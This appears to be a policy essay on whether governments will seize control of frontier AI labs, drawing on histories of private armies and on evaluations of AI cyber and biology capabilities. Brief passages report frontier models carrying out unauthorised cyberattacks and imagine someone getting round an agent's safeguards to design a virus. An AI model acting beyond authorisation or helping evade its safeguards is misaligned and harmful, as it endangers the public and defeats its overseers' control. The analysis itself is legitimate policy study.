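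On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July, but Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft. By his account, it stopped about 200 kilometres from the city, after the president of Belarus brokered a deal. Putin then disclosed that the state had paid Wagner more than 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, in the previous year. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August, and the defence ministry took over much of what remained of Wagner.

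Russia could almost certainly have defeated Wagner in a long fight, but Putin negotiated, presumably because he did not want that fight on the road to Moscow. Prigozhin rebelled when the state tried to bring him under control, so trying to subordinate a private force can provoke the kind of revolt it is meant to prevent.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX sells communications rather than force. Its Starlink satellites provide internet access through small portable terminals. The service reached Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian units soon relied on it to talk to each other, direct artillery and fly drones.

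In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with unmanned boats guided by Starlink. The service did not work there, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused Ukrainian officials' request to switch it on. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson gave the first account of this in his 2023 biography of Musk. He wrote that Musk had cut the service during the attack, but corrected this after publication. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage elsewhere, during Ukraine's counteroffensive around Kherson. SpaceX disputed the report.

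Ukraine's government had the authority, boats and explosives for the attack, but it also needed a service controlled by an American company, which decided where the military could use it. Ukraine put up with this because it had no comparable alternative and no way to compel the company.

The US government was in a stronger position than Ukraine. Musk said that American sanctions had kept the service off in Crimea and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to activate it. No such order came, so his claim was never tested. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. The contract made the US government a paying customer with its own terms, but SpaceX still owned the satellites. A government that depends on a foreign AI company would be in a position closer to Ukraine's than to that of the United States.

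### Hacking under licence

The US Constitution still lets Congress grant letters of marque, and some Republicans want to use them against cybercriminals. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*. It would let the president commission "privately armed and equipped persons and entities" to seize the people and property behind cybercrime outside the United States. Its definition of a criminal enterprise includes foreign governments, so a private company could in principle receive a licence to seize another state's property.

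Senator Mike Lee's Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, of July 2026, keeps more of the old privateering system. According to *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2026), holders of a letter would post a bond, log everything they did and avoid knowingly targeting US citizens. The president could take up to 15% of the assets they recovered to pay for bounties. Nobody could sue holders for acts the letter authorised. The summary includes no equivalent of the prize court, which decided after each capture whether the privateer had taken the right ship.

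Neither bill has got far. Schweikert's was referred to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and WTFVote's tracking page, *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, lists no later action. Lee's went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the day he introduced it, and in September Hardy's *Missed the Marque* (2026) described it as "going nowhere". Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

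President Trump has taken a step in this direction without Congress. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of 12 August, sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy the computers of foreign criminal groups. Government agencies used to do this work themselves, with companies in a supporting role, according to Montana Public Radio's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026).

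The companies may propose targets, but two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. They cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law. The companies may not target groups that belong to a foreign government or take all their direction from one. A company may also have to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

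Defense One (2026) quotes one commentator who calls this privateering, because private actors would carry out offensive operations on the government's behalf. Hardy calls it a contractor programme, which is more accurate. A privateer chose his own targets within the terms of his licence and made his income from what he captured, whereas these companies need permission for every operation and the memorandum promises them no share of anything. Hardy doubts that good companies will join on such terms. He adds that the programme relies on an exception for law enforcement in the US anti-hacking statute, and that no court has tested whether the exception covers a private company. By mid-October the government was looking for people to lead the programme but had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*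 (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The armed forces are more cautious. Contractors already sell them hacking tools, but only uniformed personnel may use the tools against an adversary, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard* (2026) points out. A pilot scheme in the Senate's annual defence bill would let contractors break into foreign systems under the direction of US Cyber Command, but only the military would carry out any damaging attacks. Supporters want the extra people, and some experts cited in Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) estimate that China has ten times as many cyber operators as the United States. In the same article, Gary Brown, a former legal adviser to Cyber Command, warns that contractors who run such operations from their own computers could become legitimate military targets. Congress had still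 not agreed on the defence bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Useful, distant and eventually subordinate

Governments in these cases tolerated private force for as long as it was useful, so the cases do not support the claim that states cannot tolerate it. Governments tolerated it most easily when the violence happened abroad, where other people bore most of the harm. But the division between home and abroad can shift. Compact's *Neoliberalism Comes for the Warfare State* reports that Erik Prince, founder of the military contractor Blackwater, has pitched the White House a $25 billion plan for privately run deportations from the United States.

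States usually stepped in after something had gone wrong. Britain began to regulate the East India Company after a financial crisis and took over its army after a rebellion. Putin funded Wagner until its leader was feuding openly with the defence ministry. States rarely acted like Hobbes's prudent actor, who strikes before a rival becomes dangerous. If a private holder of AI could become too strong to control before it causes a visible crisis, this record is a reason to doubt forecasts that the state will take control in time.

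When states did act, their remedies ranged from banning privateering, to absorbing the Company's army and much of Wagner, to signing a contract with SpaceX. Only the Company's case looks much like nationalisation, and ministers had already supervised the Company for more than seventy years.

The historical sample is also biased. Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units in the Europe of 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Most of the others disappeared because stronger states absorbed them, but private forces overthrew a few. In the late 1440s the republic of Milan hired the mercenary commander Francesco Sforza to defend it. He changed sides, starved the city and became its duke in 1450. Studying only the states that lasted exaggerates how often states brought private armies under control, because those that failed are less likely to be in the sample. Historians also write more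 about private forces that caused a crisis than about the many guards and escorts who caused no trouble, which makes private force look more dangerous than it usually is.

The British state eventually absorbed the East India Company's private army, but by then the Company had defeated another state, Bengal. In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, objected to the Company's new fortifications at Calcutta and captured the town. The Company returned with reinforcements, made a secret agreement with one of the nawab's commanders and overthrew the nawab the following year.

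## The argument that states will not leave decisive AI in private hands

Britain tolerated the East India Company's army partly because it was too far away to threaten London. In March 2026 two American writers argued that distance will not protect governments from frontier AI in the same way. In their view, if the technology becomes as powerful as its developers expect, a company that controls it will rival the state, and no state will accept that.

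Both writers were responding to the quarrel between Anthropic and the Department of War. The technology analyst Ben Thompson published *Anthropic and Alignment* on Stratechery on 2 March, a few days after the government announced that it would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Noah Smith's later Noahpinion post, *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, quotes Thompson at length and adds the idea of the monopoly on force.

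### From North Korea to Anthropic

Thompson begins with international law, which he considers fake because nobody stands above states to enforce it. The ability to coerce is what counts between states. The United States could bomb Iran, but it can't do the same to North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. A single kind of weapon can therefore limit what even the strongest state is free to do.

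Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2026 that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson asks what would follow if the comparison were literally true. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, he argues, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy it. To the extent that AI is comparable, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the military. Thompson sees only two options. Either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

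Thompson writes that he does not want Anthropic destroyed. He agrees with Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, that elected leaders and not executives should regulate the military. Luckey's argument is a democratic one, but Thompson's would apply equally to a dictatorship because it depends only on who has the guns.

Smith argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because a state that a private militia could defeat could no longer make laws or protect anyone. By "monopoly" he evidently means superior force. He points out that Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs, because even a single bomb would give its owner local superiority over the military.

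Smith also says that Americans may not own a tank with a working main gun, which is not quite right. Federal law lets a private owner register such a gun as a "destructive device", though some states forbid it. The US government therefore draws the line between licensing a weapon and banning it somewhere above a single tank.

Smith's most dramatic cases involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argues that if one company controlled it, its head would in effect be emperor of the Earth. If several companies did, their heads would be warlords, and every government would be subordinate to them.

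### The argument in five premises

Put together, the two essays make roughly this argument:

1. A state must be able to defeat any armed rival within its territory. Smith states this outright, and Thompson takes it for granted when he treats force as the basis of law.
2. Frontier AI will give whoever controls it a power that rivals the state's armed force. Both writers treat this as a forecast, and both rely heavily on what people in the industry, especially Amodei, expect.
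3. A company that held such AI and was free to refuse the state's orders would end the state's superiority. Both writers hold this.
4. The state can act before the company becomes too strong to control. Neither writer argues for this. Thompson assumes it, because a government can destroy Anthropic or remove its chief executive only while the government is still the stronger party.
5. A state that sees such a danger and can remove it will do so. Both writers hold this too.

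It would follow that the state will bring frontier AI under its control before AI becomes decisive.

Smith expects only that states will *try* to seize control "in some way" once it becomes likely that frontier AI will be a weapon of mass destruction. A state needs only a motive to try, but it must also act in time to succeed.

Most states could not take over these companies even if they moved early. The governments of China, Russia and the European Union would have as much to fear from an all-powerful American company as the US government, but none of them can send officials to its headquarters. They could build their own systems, steal a copy, or try to make sure that nobody has the technology. As an example of the last option, Thompson himself argues that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons and China is cut off from advanced chips, China's best move may be to destroy TSMC, which makes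 them. The argument therefore implies a takeover only by the state where the company is based, and sabotage, theft or an arms race by other states.

Smith also worries about the people who use AI. He imagines an angry teenager who gets round the safeguards on an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, and has it design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. A state might still allow such agents because the economy would suffer too much without them, just as it allows cars even though they can also kill a crowd. But Smith sees no good reason to allow agents without any licences or monitoring. This argument supports regulating access but not taking over the developers, since a government laboratory that released the same agent to the public would create the same danger.

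### Forecasts of a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made a similar prediction in June 2024. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay on the future of AI, he forecasts that the US government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028, with work under way as early as late 2026. He also predicts that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge, Congress will spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers will move to a secure site.

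Aschenbrenner gives more practical reasons than Thompson or Smith. He argues that a private company cannot protect its weights from Chinese spies and that commercial competition will tempt it to neglect safety. He also thinks that the head of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and that no sane chain of command would leave such a weapon with a chief executive.

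Aschenbrenner does not expect outright nationalisation, though he thinks it possible. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government. In the retrospective *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach nevertheless describes the plan as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. The two descriptions are compatible if soft nationalisation counts as nationalisation, but they show how easily people can agree on a forecast and mean different things by it.

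By early December 2026 the record was mixed. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, to change the mood in Washington. Something like that has happened. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and that industry leaders are among those asking Congress to intervene.

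The government's response has been much milder than he predicted. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that an executive order of 2 June asked companies, but did not require them, to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. In September the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with President Trump that was also voluntary and relied largely on auditors. The labs have not merged into a national effort either. When Anthropic began trading as a public company in November, Zvi's *AI #195* listed new, competing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

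None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's forecast, which runs to the end of 2028. He also said that the government would start late and badly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for about $6,000 in research funding, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The merger and the secure site are better tests of the forecast than a closer relationship with defence contractors, which could describe almost anything.

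Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, predicts nationalisation for a different reason. At a conference in March 2026, he said that if Silicon Valley took white-collar workers' jobs and also refused to serve the military, left and right would unite behind nationalising the industry (Gioino, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, 2026). In June he predicted that within two years, public ownership of half of each AI company would look like a modest demand (The Next Web, *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*, 2026).

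Karp has a commercial interest in AI labs obeying the government. His company, Palantir, integrates frontier models, including Claude, into the systems it sells to the military, and Gioino notes that losing Anthropic would force Palantir to rework its products mid-contract. Karp's prediction could still be right. It depends on voters' anger about jobs, so it could come true even if AI never became a weapon.

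Some proposals for public ownership have little to do with force. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would give the public dividends, votes and seats on their boards. Trump said the government might take stakes in the companies so that Americans could share in their profits. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration already held stakes in about twenty private companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been suggesting a government stake to officials. A government shareholding in OpenAI would therefore not prove Thompson right. It would be better evidence if officials took the shares to stop the company from becoming too powerful. But Sanders also wants his fund to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans, so the motives of sharing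 profits and limiting the companies' power can be hard to separate.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, opposes nationalisation but thinks AI companies have invited it. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks blamed executives for alarming the public, above all with predictions of mass unemployment, and said he could almost support the Sanders plan as a tax on their stupidity. He stopped short because he feared a government-run AI that could watch citizens and rewrite history.

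Thompson's essay makes much the same criticism of the nuclear comparison, since he takes his most important premise from Amodei's own statements. Sacks rejects that comparison. He told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that consumers can use the best models on their phones, which makes AI "quite different" from nuclear weapons even though it has military uses. That reply was weaker once Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public. Sacks has also described Mythos as being at the level of a cyber weapon, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

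Executives' statements can affect how soon officials see frontier AI as a threat, but not whether it is one. If the technology will rival an army, officials would eventually have found that out even if executives had been more discreet. If it won't, the executives' statements have caused them avoidable trouble with the government.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The conclusion depends on how powerful AI becomes, and Thompson admits that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful" as to rival the US military. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?*, a blogger's reply to Thompson's essay, objects that he wants to use an unproven prediction to settle a present dispute. Amodei's remark is weak support for that prediction, because he was criticising chip exports, not assessing the military power of a model.

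The best answer is Hobbes's case for acting first, since a state that waits for proof that a company can defeat it may not get that proof until it has been defeated. This is a good reason for a government to inspect AI companies, help them protect their model weights and avoid depending on one supplier. It is a much weaker reason to destroy a company over a power it does not yet have, because the government would certainly lose a valuable industry to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

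The word "control" is also ambiguous, with at least three meanings: owning a company, licensing what it does, and having the final say when it and the government disagree. Thompson asks only that the government have the final say, and under his first option Anthropic's shareholders keep everything they own. Smith speaks of seizing control "in some way", while Karp means ownership. If a state can protect its superiority by having the final say, it has no reason under this argument to buy or confiscate anything.

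Someone who expects a fuller takeover can reply that final authority means little if the government can't enforce it. That is why a licence would not be enough for a nuclear bomb. Aschenbrenner notes that American companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. By this reasoning, the more AI resembles a nuclear bomb, the more likely the state is to insist on holding the weights itself. Yet Aschenbrenner concedes that even the government project he envisions would leave more in private hands than any earlier programme for a weapon of mass destruction.

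Thompson's choice between submission and destruction seems to leave out the obvious remedy, which is to stop doing business with Anthropic. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes, argued that the department should simply have cancelled the contract. Thompson himself says that the stand-off might be ending properly if another supplier takes Anthropic's place, and within days OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work. Congress could also pass a law on military AI or surveillance. Birchtree emphasizes that it had not done so, which meant the department's demands expressed the will of the executive branch, not the legislature.

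Thompson could say that a new law belongs under his first option, because he wants Anthropic to leave these decisions to Congress and the president. But "submission" would then include ordinary obedience to the law, which nearly every company already accepts. Anthropic could obey every statute and still decline to sell a particular service.

He has a better answer to the proposal to cancel the contract. Switching suppliers would get the military another model, but Anthropic would still have its own. If those models could rival an army, the government would have lost its influence over the company without reducing the danger. So the choice may be nearly as stark as he says for a future decisive AI, but it was less stark for Claude in March 2026, and his essay moves between the two cases with little warning.

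He supports open-source AI, arguing that many people will build powerful models whatever the leading companies do, that the best defence against AI will be more AI, and that widely available models are therefore safer. If he is right, no single company will rival the state, but the state will not control the technology either. Aschenbrenner doubts that this could last, because he expects training at the frontier to become so expensive that only two or three developers remain. He also thinks that publishing the best models would give China, North Korea and terrorists access to them.

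Even a government with a strong reason to act may not act in time. Smith partly concedes this when he predicts that the public will not see AI agents as weapons until somebody uses one in an attack, just as few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001. He fears that the damage could be enormous by then. The histories of private armies and trading companies also suggest that governments tend to step in after a crisis.

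American politics makes early action harder still. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if they slow it down, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. AP reports that Trump resists anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to competition with other countries. His reasoning exposes a conflict within the argument, because a government that fears a company at home may fear a foreign state more and leave the company alone as its best hope of staying ahead.

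The government may also need the company's product. Gioino reports that the department was relying on Claude to prepare for strikes on Iran while it was threatening to blacklist Anthropic. A government can still punish a supplier it depends on, but doing so will hurt both of them.

Aschenbrenner replies that governments can be very slow and then very fast. In late February 2020 many American officials were still playing down Covid-19, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of the economy. He thinks AI will provoke a similar reaction once the danger is close enough. That is plausible if the warning signs are hard to miss. But while a late response to Covid-19 could still save many lives, a company with decisive AI might use the delay to make itself harder to govern.

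Banks, cloud companies and satellite operators also have great power, and states have mostly left them in private hands. A commenter on Smith's essay consistently concluded that if the government needs to nationalise AI, it should nationalise satellites too, since Elon Musk had been conducting something like his own foreign policy with Starlink. If an argument for taking over AI companies applies equally to these other companies, the fact that they have long stayed private counts against it.

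Thompson and Smith can answer that none of these companies could defeat the state. A large bank can wreck an economy, but officials can take it over in a weekend. In March 2023, American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and reopened it under new management on the Monday. Police can enter a cloud company's data centres. A state can depend on a company without losing authority over it, as long as it can still send in officials.

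This answer saves the argument but narrows it to companies able to resist the state. Refusals like Anthropic's, or Musk's over Crimea, make a company a difficult supplier, not a rival to the armed forces. Banks are also an awkward precedent for nationalisation, because governments license them, inspect their books and seize those that fail, but usually sell them back to private owners.

### Five features for comparing AI with earlier technologies

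Thompson and Smith compare AI with nuclear weapons because both might be immensely powerful, but a technology's power alone does not determine who controls it. Five other features help explain why states kept some dangerous technologies to themselves, licensed others and lost control of a few.

Whoever pays for a technology usually sets the first rules for it. The US government funded nuclear weapons from the beginning, whereas private companies developed AI for civilian customers. Thompson made this point in a follow-up to his essay, according to RDCO's summary in *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), but he still expected governments to demand control of a sufficiently powerful technology. A state that took over the AI companies would have to replace the money that investors and customers now provide.

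A state can more easily control a technology that depends on physical inputs it can guard. Nuclear bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. Frontier AI requires advanced chips and large data centres, which are fairly easy to find, but guarding them gives a government more control over the training of new models than over existing ones.

If a state waits too long to seize a frontier AI model, copies may already have spread beyond its reach. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) summarises a March 2026 interview in which Thompson said that fissile material is trackable and hard to spread, and that model weights are neither. Seizing Anthropic's offices would not give a government control of every copy of Claude that had already leaked or been stolen.

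A large civilian market makes it hard for a state to keep a technology for itself. Millions of people and businesses would object if they lost it, and the companies that serve them may improve it faster than a government laboratory could. Robert Noyce, who co-founded the chip companies Fairchild and Intel, sold chips to the military but would not design them exclusively for it, because only the wider market could pay for the next generation. Thompson sees the same pattern in AI on a much larger scale. TBPN Digest reports his view that investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year makes sense only if the companies can sell to everyone.

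Some technologies do harm directly, and others only help people to do it. A nuclear bomb destroys a city by itself. The teenager in Smith's example needs a laboratory to make his virus, and an AI system that plans a military attack needs drones, missiles or soldiers to carry it out. States can often police those other means and leave the assisting technology alone. But for some attacks the software may itself be the weapon, because an AI agent needs only a network connection to break into a hospital's computers or shut down a power grid.

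## Whether frontier AI is a coercive capability

The harm an AI agent does by shutting down a hospital's computers does not by itself make anyone obey. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt is most useful when its holder keeps it in reserve, because the victim gives in to avoid damage that has not yet happened. To coerce someone, the holder must make a believable threat and be able to call off the attack if the victim complies.

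Thompson and Smith compare future AI with nuclear weapons, but a frontier model could be a weapon, a component of weapons, a source of expertise for people who make weapons, or a general-purpose technology that raises a country's overall power. A state has much more reason to monopolise some of these than others.

### Weapons, components, expertise and general-purpose technology

An AI agent that could black out a city on command would be a weapon, because it would do the harm itself. A state can license private pistols, but it has good reason to insist that it alone possess any weapon strong enough to threaten its superiority in force.

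A model that picks out vehicles in drone footage is a component of a weapon, like the engine of a tank. An army mostly needs a reliable supply of components, which it can get through a contract or a second supplier. The exception is a component much harder to obtain than the rest of the weapon, which is why governments guard enriched uranium almost as closely as finished bombs.

AI can also provide expertise to someone trying to make a weapon. Noahpinion distinguishes chatbots, which could teach or persuade people to do harm, from newer agents, which can carry out the tasks themselves. States rarely monopolise expertise. Universities teach microbiology to thousands of students, while governments mainly restrict dangerous samples, some equipment and a few secrets. Governments would have to restrict expertise too if the lack of it were the only thing still stopping many people from causing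 a massacre. Even then, they would need to control who gets the answers, which they could do without owning the AI company.

A general-purpose technology such as electricity makes a country richer and its army better equipped. Governments want it widely used within their borders, and would lose most of the benefit if they kept it to themselves. Civilian technology can still lead to weapons. A commenter whom Smith quotes points out that hobby radio-controlled aircraft led to the drones that now destroy oil refineries. An AI company with a large enough lead might deliberately use its models to design an arsenal. But it would need factories, materials and staff to build it, and officials would have a chance to notice them.

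The same model can fall into several of these categories. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Used this way, the model is part of a state's own cyber weapons. The case for a state monopoly is strongest if a model could do comparable damage without a government agency's support.

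### Attacks on simulated networks

The best evidence on whether frontier AI is a coercive capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", for models to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, a company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

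AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems.

AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The table's run counts for those two models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

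| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra runs, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra.

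These ranges are easier than real targets in important ways. In The Last Ones, the models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Zero Energy had automated protection software but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections. A wrongly configured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, though the models still had no login credentials. But AISI regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better software tools or a human guide could improve the models' performance.

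In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The newer version of Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI's simpler tests could no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

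### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI reached its own conclusion about GPT-6 Astra before the Zero Energy test. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model was "Critical", a level in its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which OpenAI had never given before.

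A model can qualify in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks that exploit them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

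One browser and one operating system are fairly weak evidence of an ability to attack "many" critical systems. The Zero Energy results better support the rating's other condition, because the models were given only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it. AISI also had no product to sell. But both assessments cover only what a model can break into, not how much damage would follow or whether a government would give in.

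### From breaking in to giving orders

In late November 2026, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, the British ministry that pays benefits and state pensions. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack AI-enabled but did not describe what the AI had done. The ministry took its online services down as a precaution, and they were still down days later, but pensions and benefits went out as normal. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the government had not publicly identified the attackers and had ordered an investigation and a review of its defences. The attack caused disruption, but there is no public sign that it made the government change a policy.

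The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It says the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make attackers more efficient without changing their goals. The agency also expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. If these forecasts are right, AI will mostly strengthen attackers who are already dangerous.

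The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that cyberattacks in general are poor tools of coercion, because their damage is usually temporary and brings little lasting benefit to an attacker who cannot follow up with physical force. Threatening a cyberattack is also difficult, since an attacker who reveals enough to be believed helps the victim find and fix the flaw.

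Cheap AI weakens the second part of Gartzke's argument. An attacker who can find new flaws for a few hundred dollars can reveal one and find another. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but this helps only if they fix them, and the NCSC complains that many organisations leave even old flaws unfixed.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that he also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Someone with that ability could do enormous economic damage even if they could not break into the army's networks.

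A threat to encryption would be more serious for the state itself. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that in early December the NSA described discoveries by frontier AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. A company that could secretly read a government's communications would have leverage over it that it could not get by breaking into a pensions ministry's systems.

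### Help with biological weapons

In biology, the main concern is that AI could supply expertise that people lack. The best experiment so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site published in February 2026. It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet.

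In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group, a difference too small to mean much. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but even the gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, could be due to chance. The best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no clear benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule out a large one.

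The participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Cyber results changed quickly between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the trial's result may not hold for newer models. But laboratory work depends on practical skill as well as information, and a better model may not help much with the skill.

Developers can limit this kind of expertise without a state takeover, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested this safeguard on open-weight protein models in October 2026. According to AISI's blog summary, it worked well, but further training might undo it.

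Even a large increase in AI's ability to help with biological weapons would not automatically make an AI company a rival to the state. A contagious virus could kill many people, but it is a poor means of governing them because it could also kill the attacker's own supporters, and nobody can recall it once the victim gives in.

### AI as a normal technology

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He argues that ordinary people use his company's chips for games, medical imaging and much else, whereas atomic bombs have no everyday use. Huang has a commercial interest in rejecting the comparison, because Amodei used it to argue against selling advanced chips to China.

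Huang is right that most uses of AI are nothing like a bomb, but a product with a billion harmless users can still give its maker something dangerous. OpenAI, for example, planned to release Astra widely but restrict its most advanced cyber capabilities, at first to a small group of testers. Huang's point is a strong argument against a state monopoly on all AI, but a much weaker one against a state monopoly on those capabilities.

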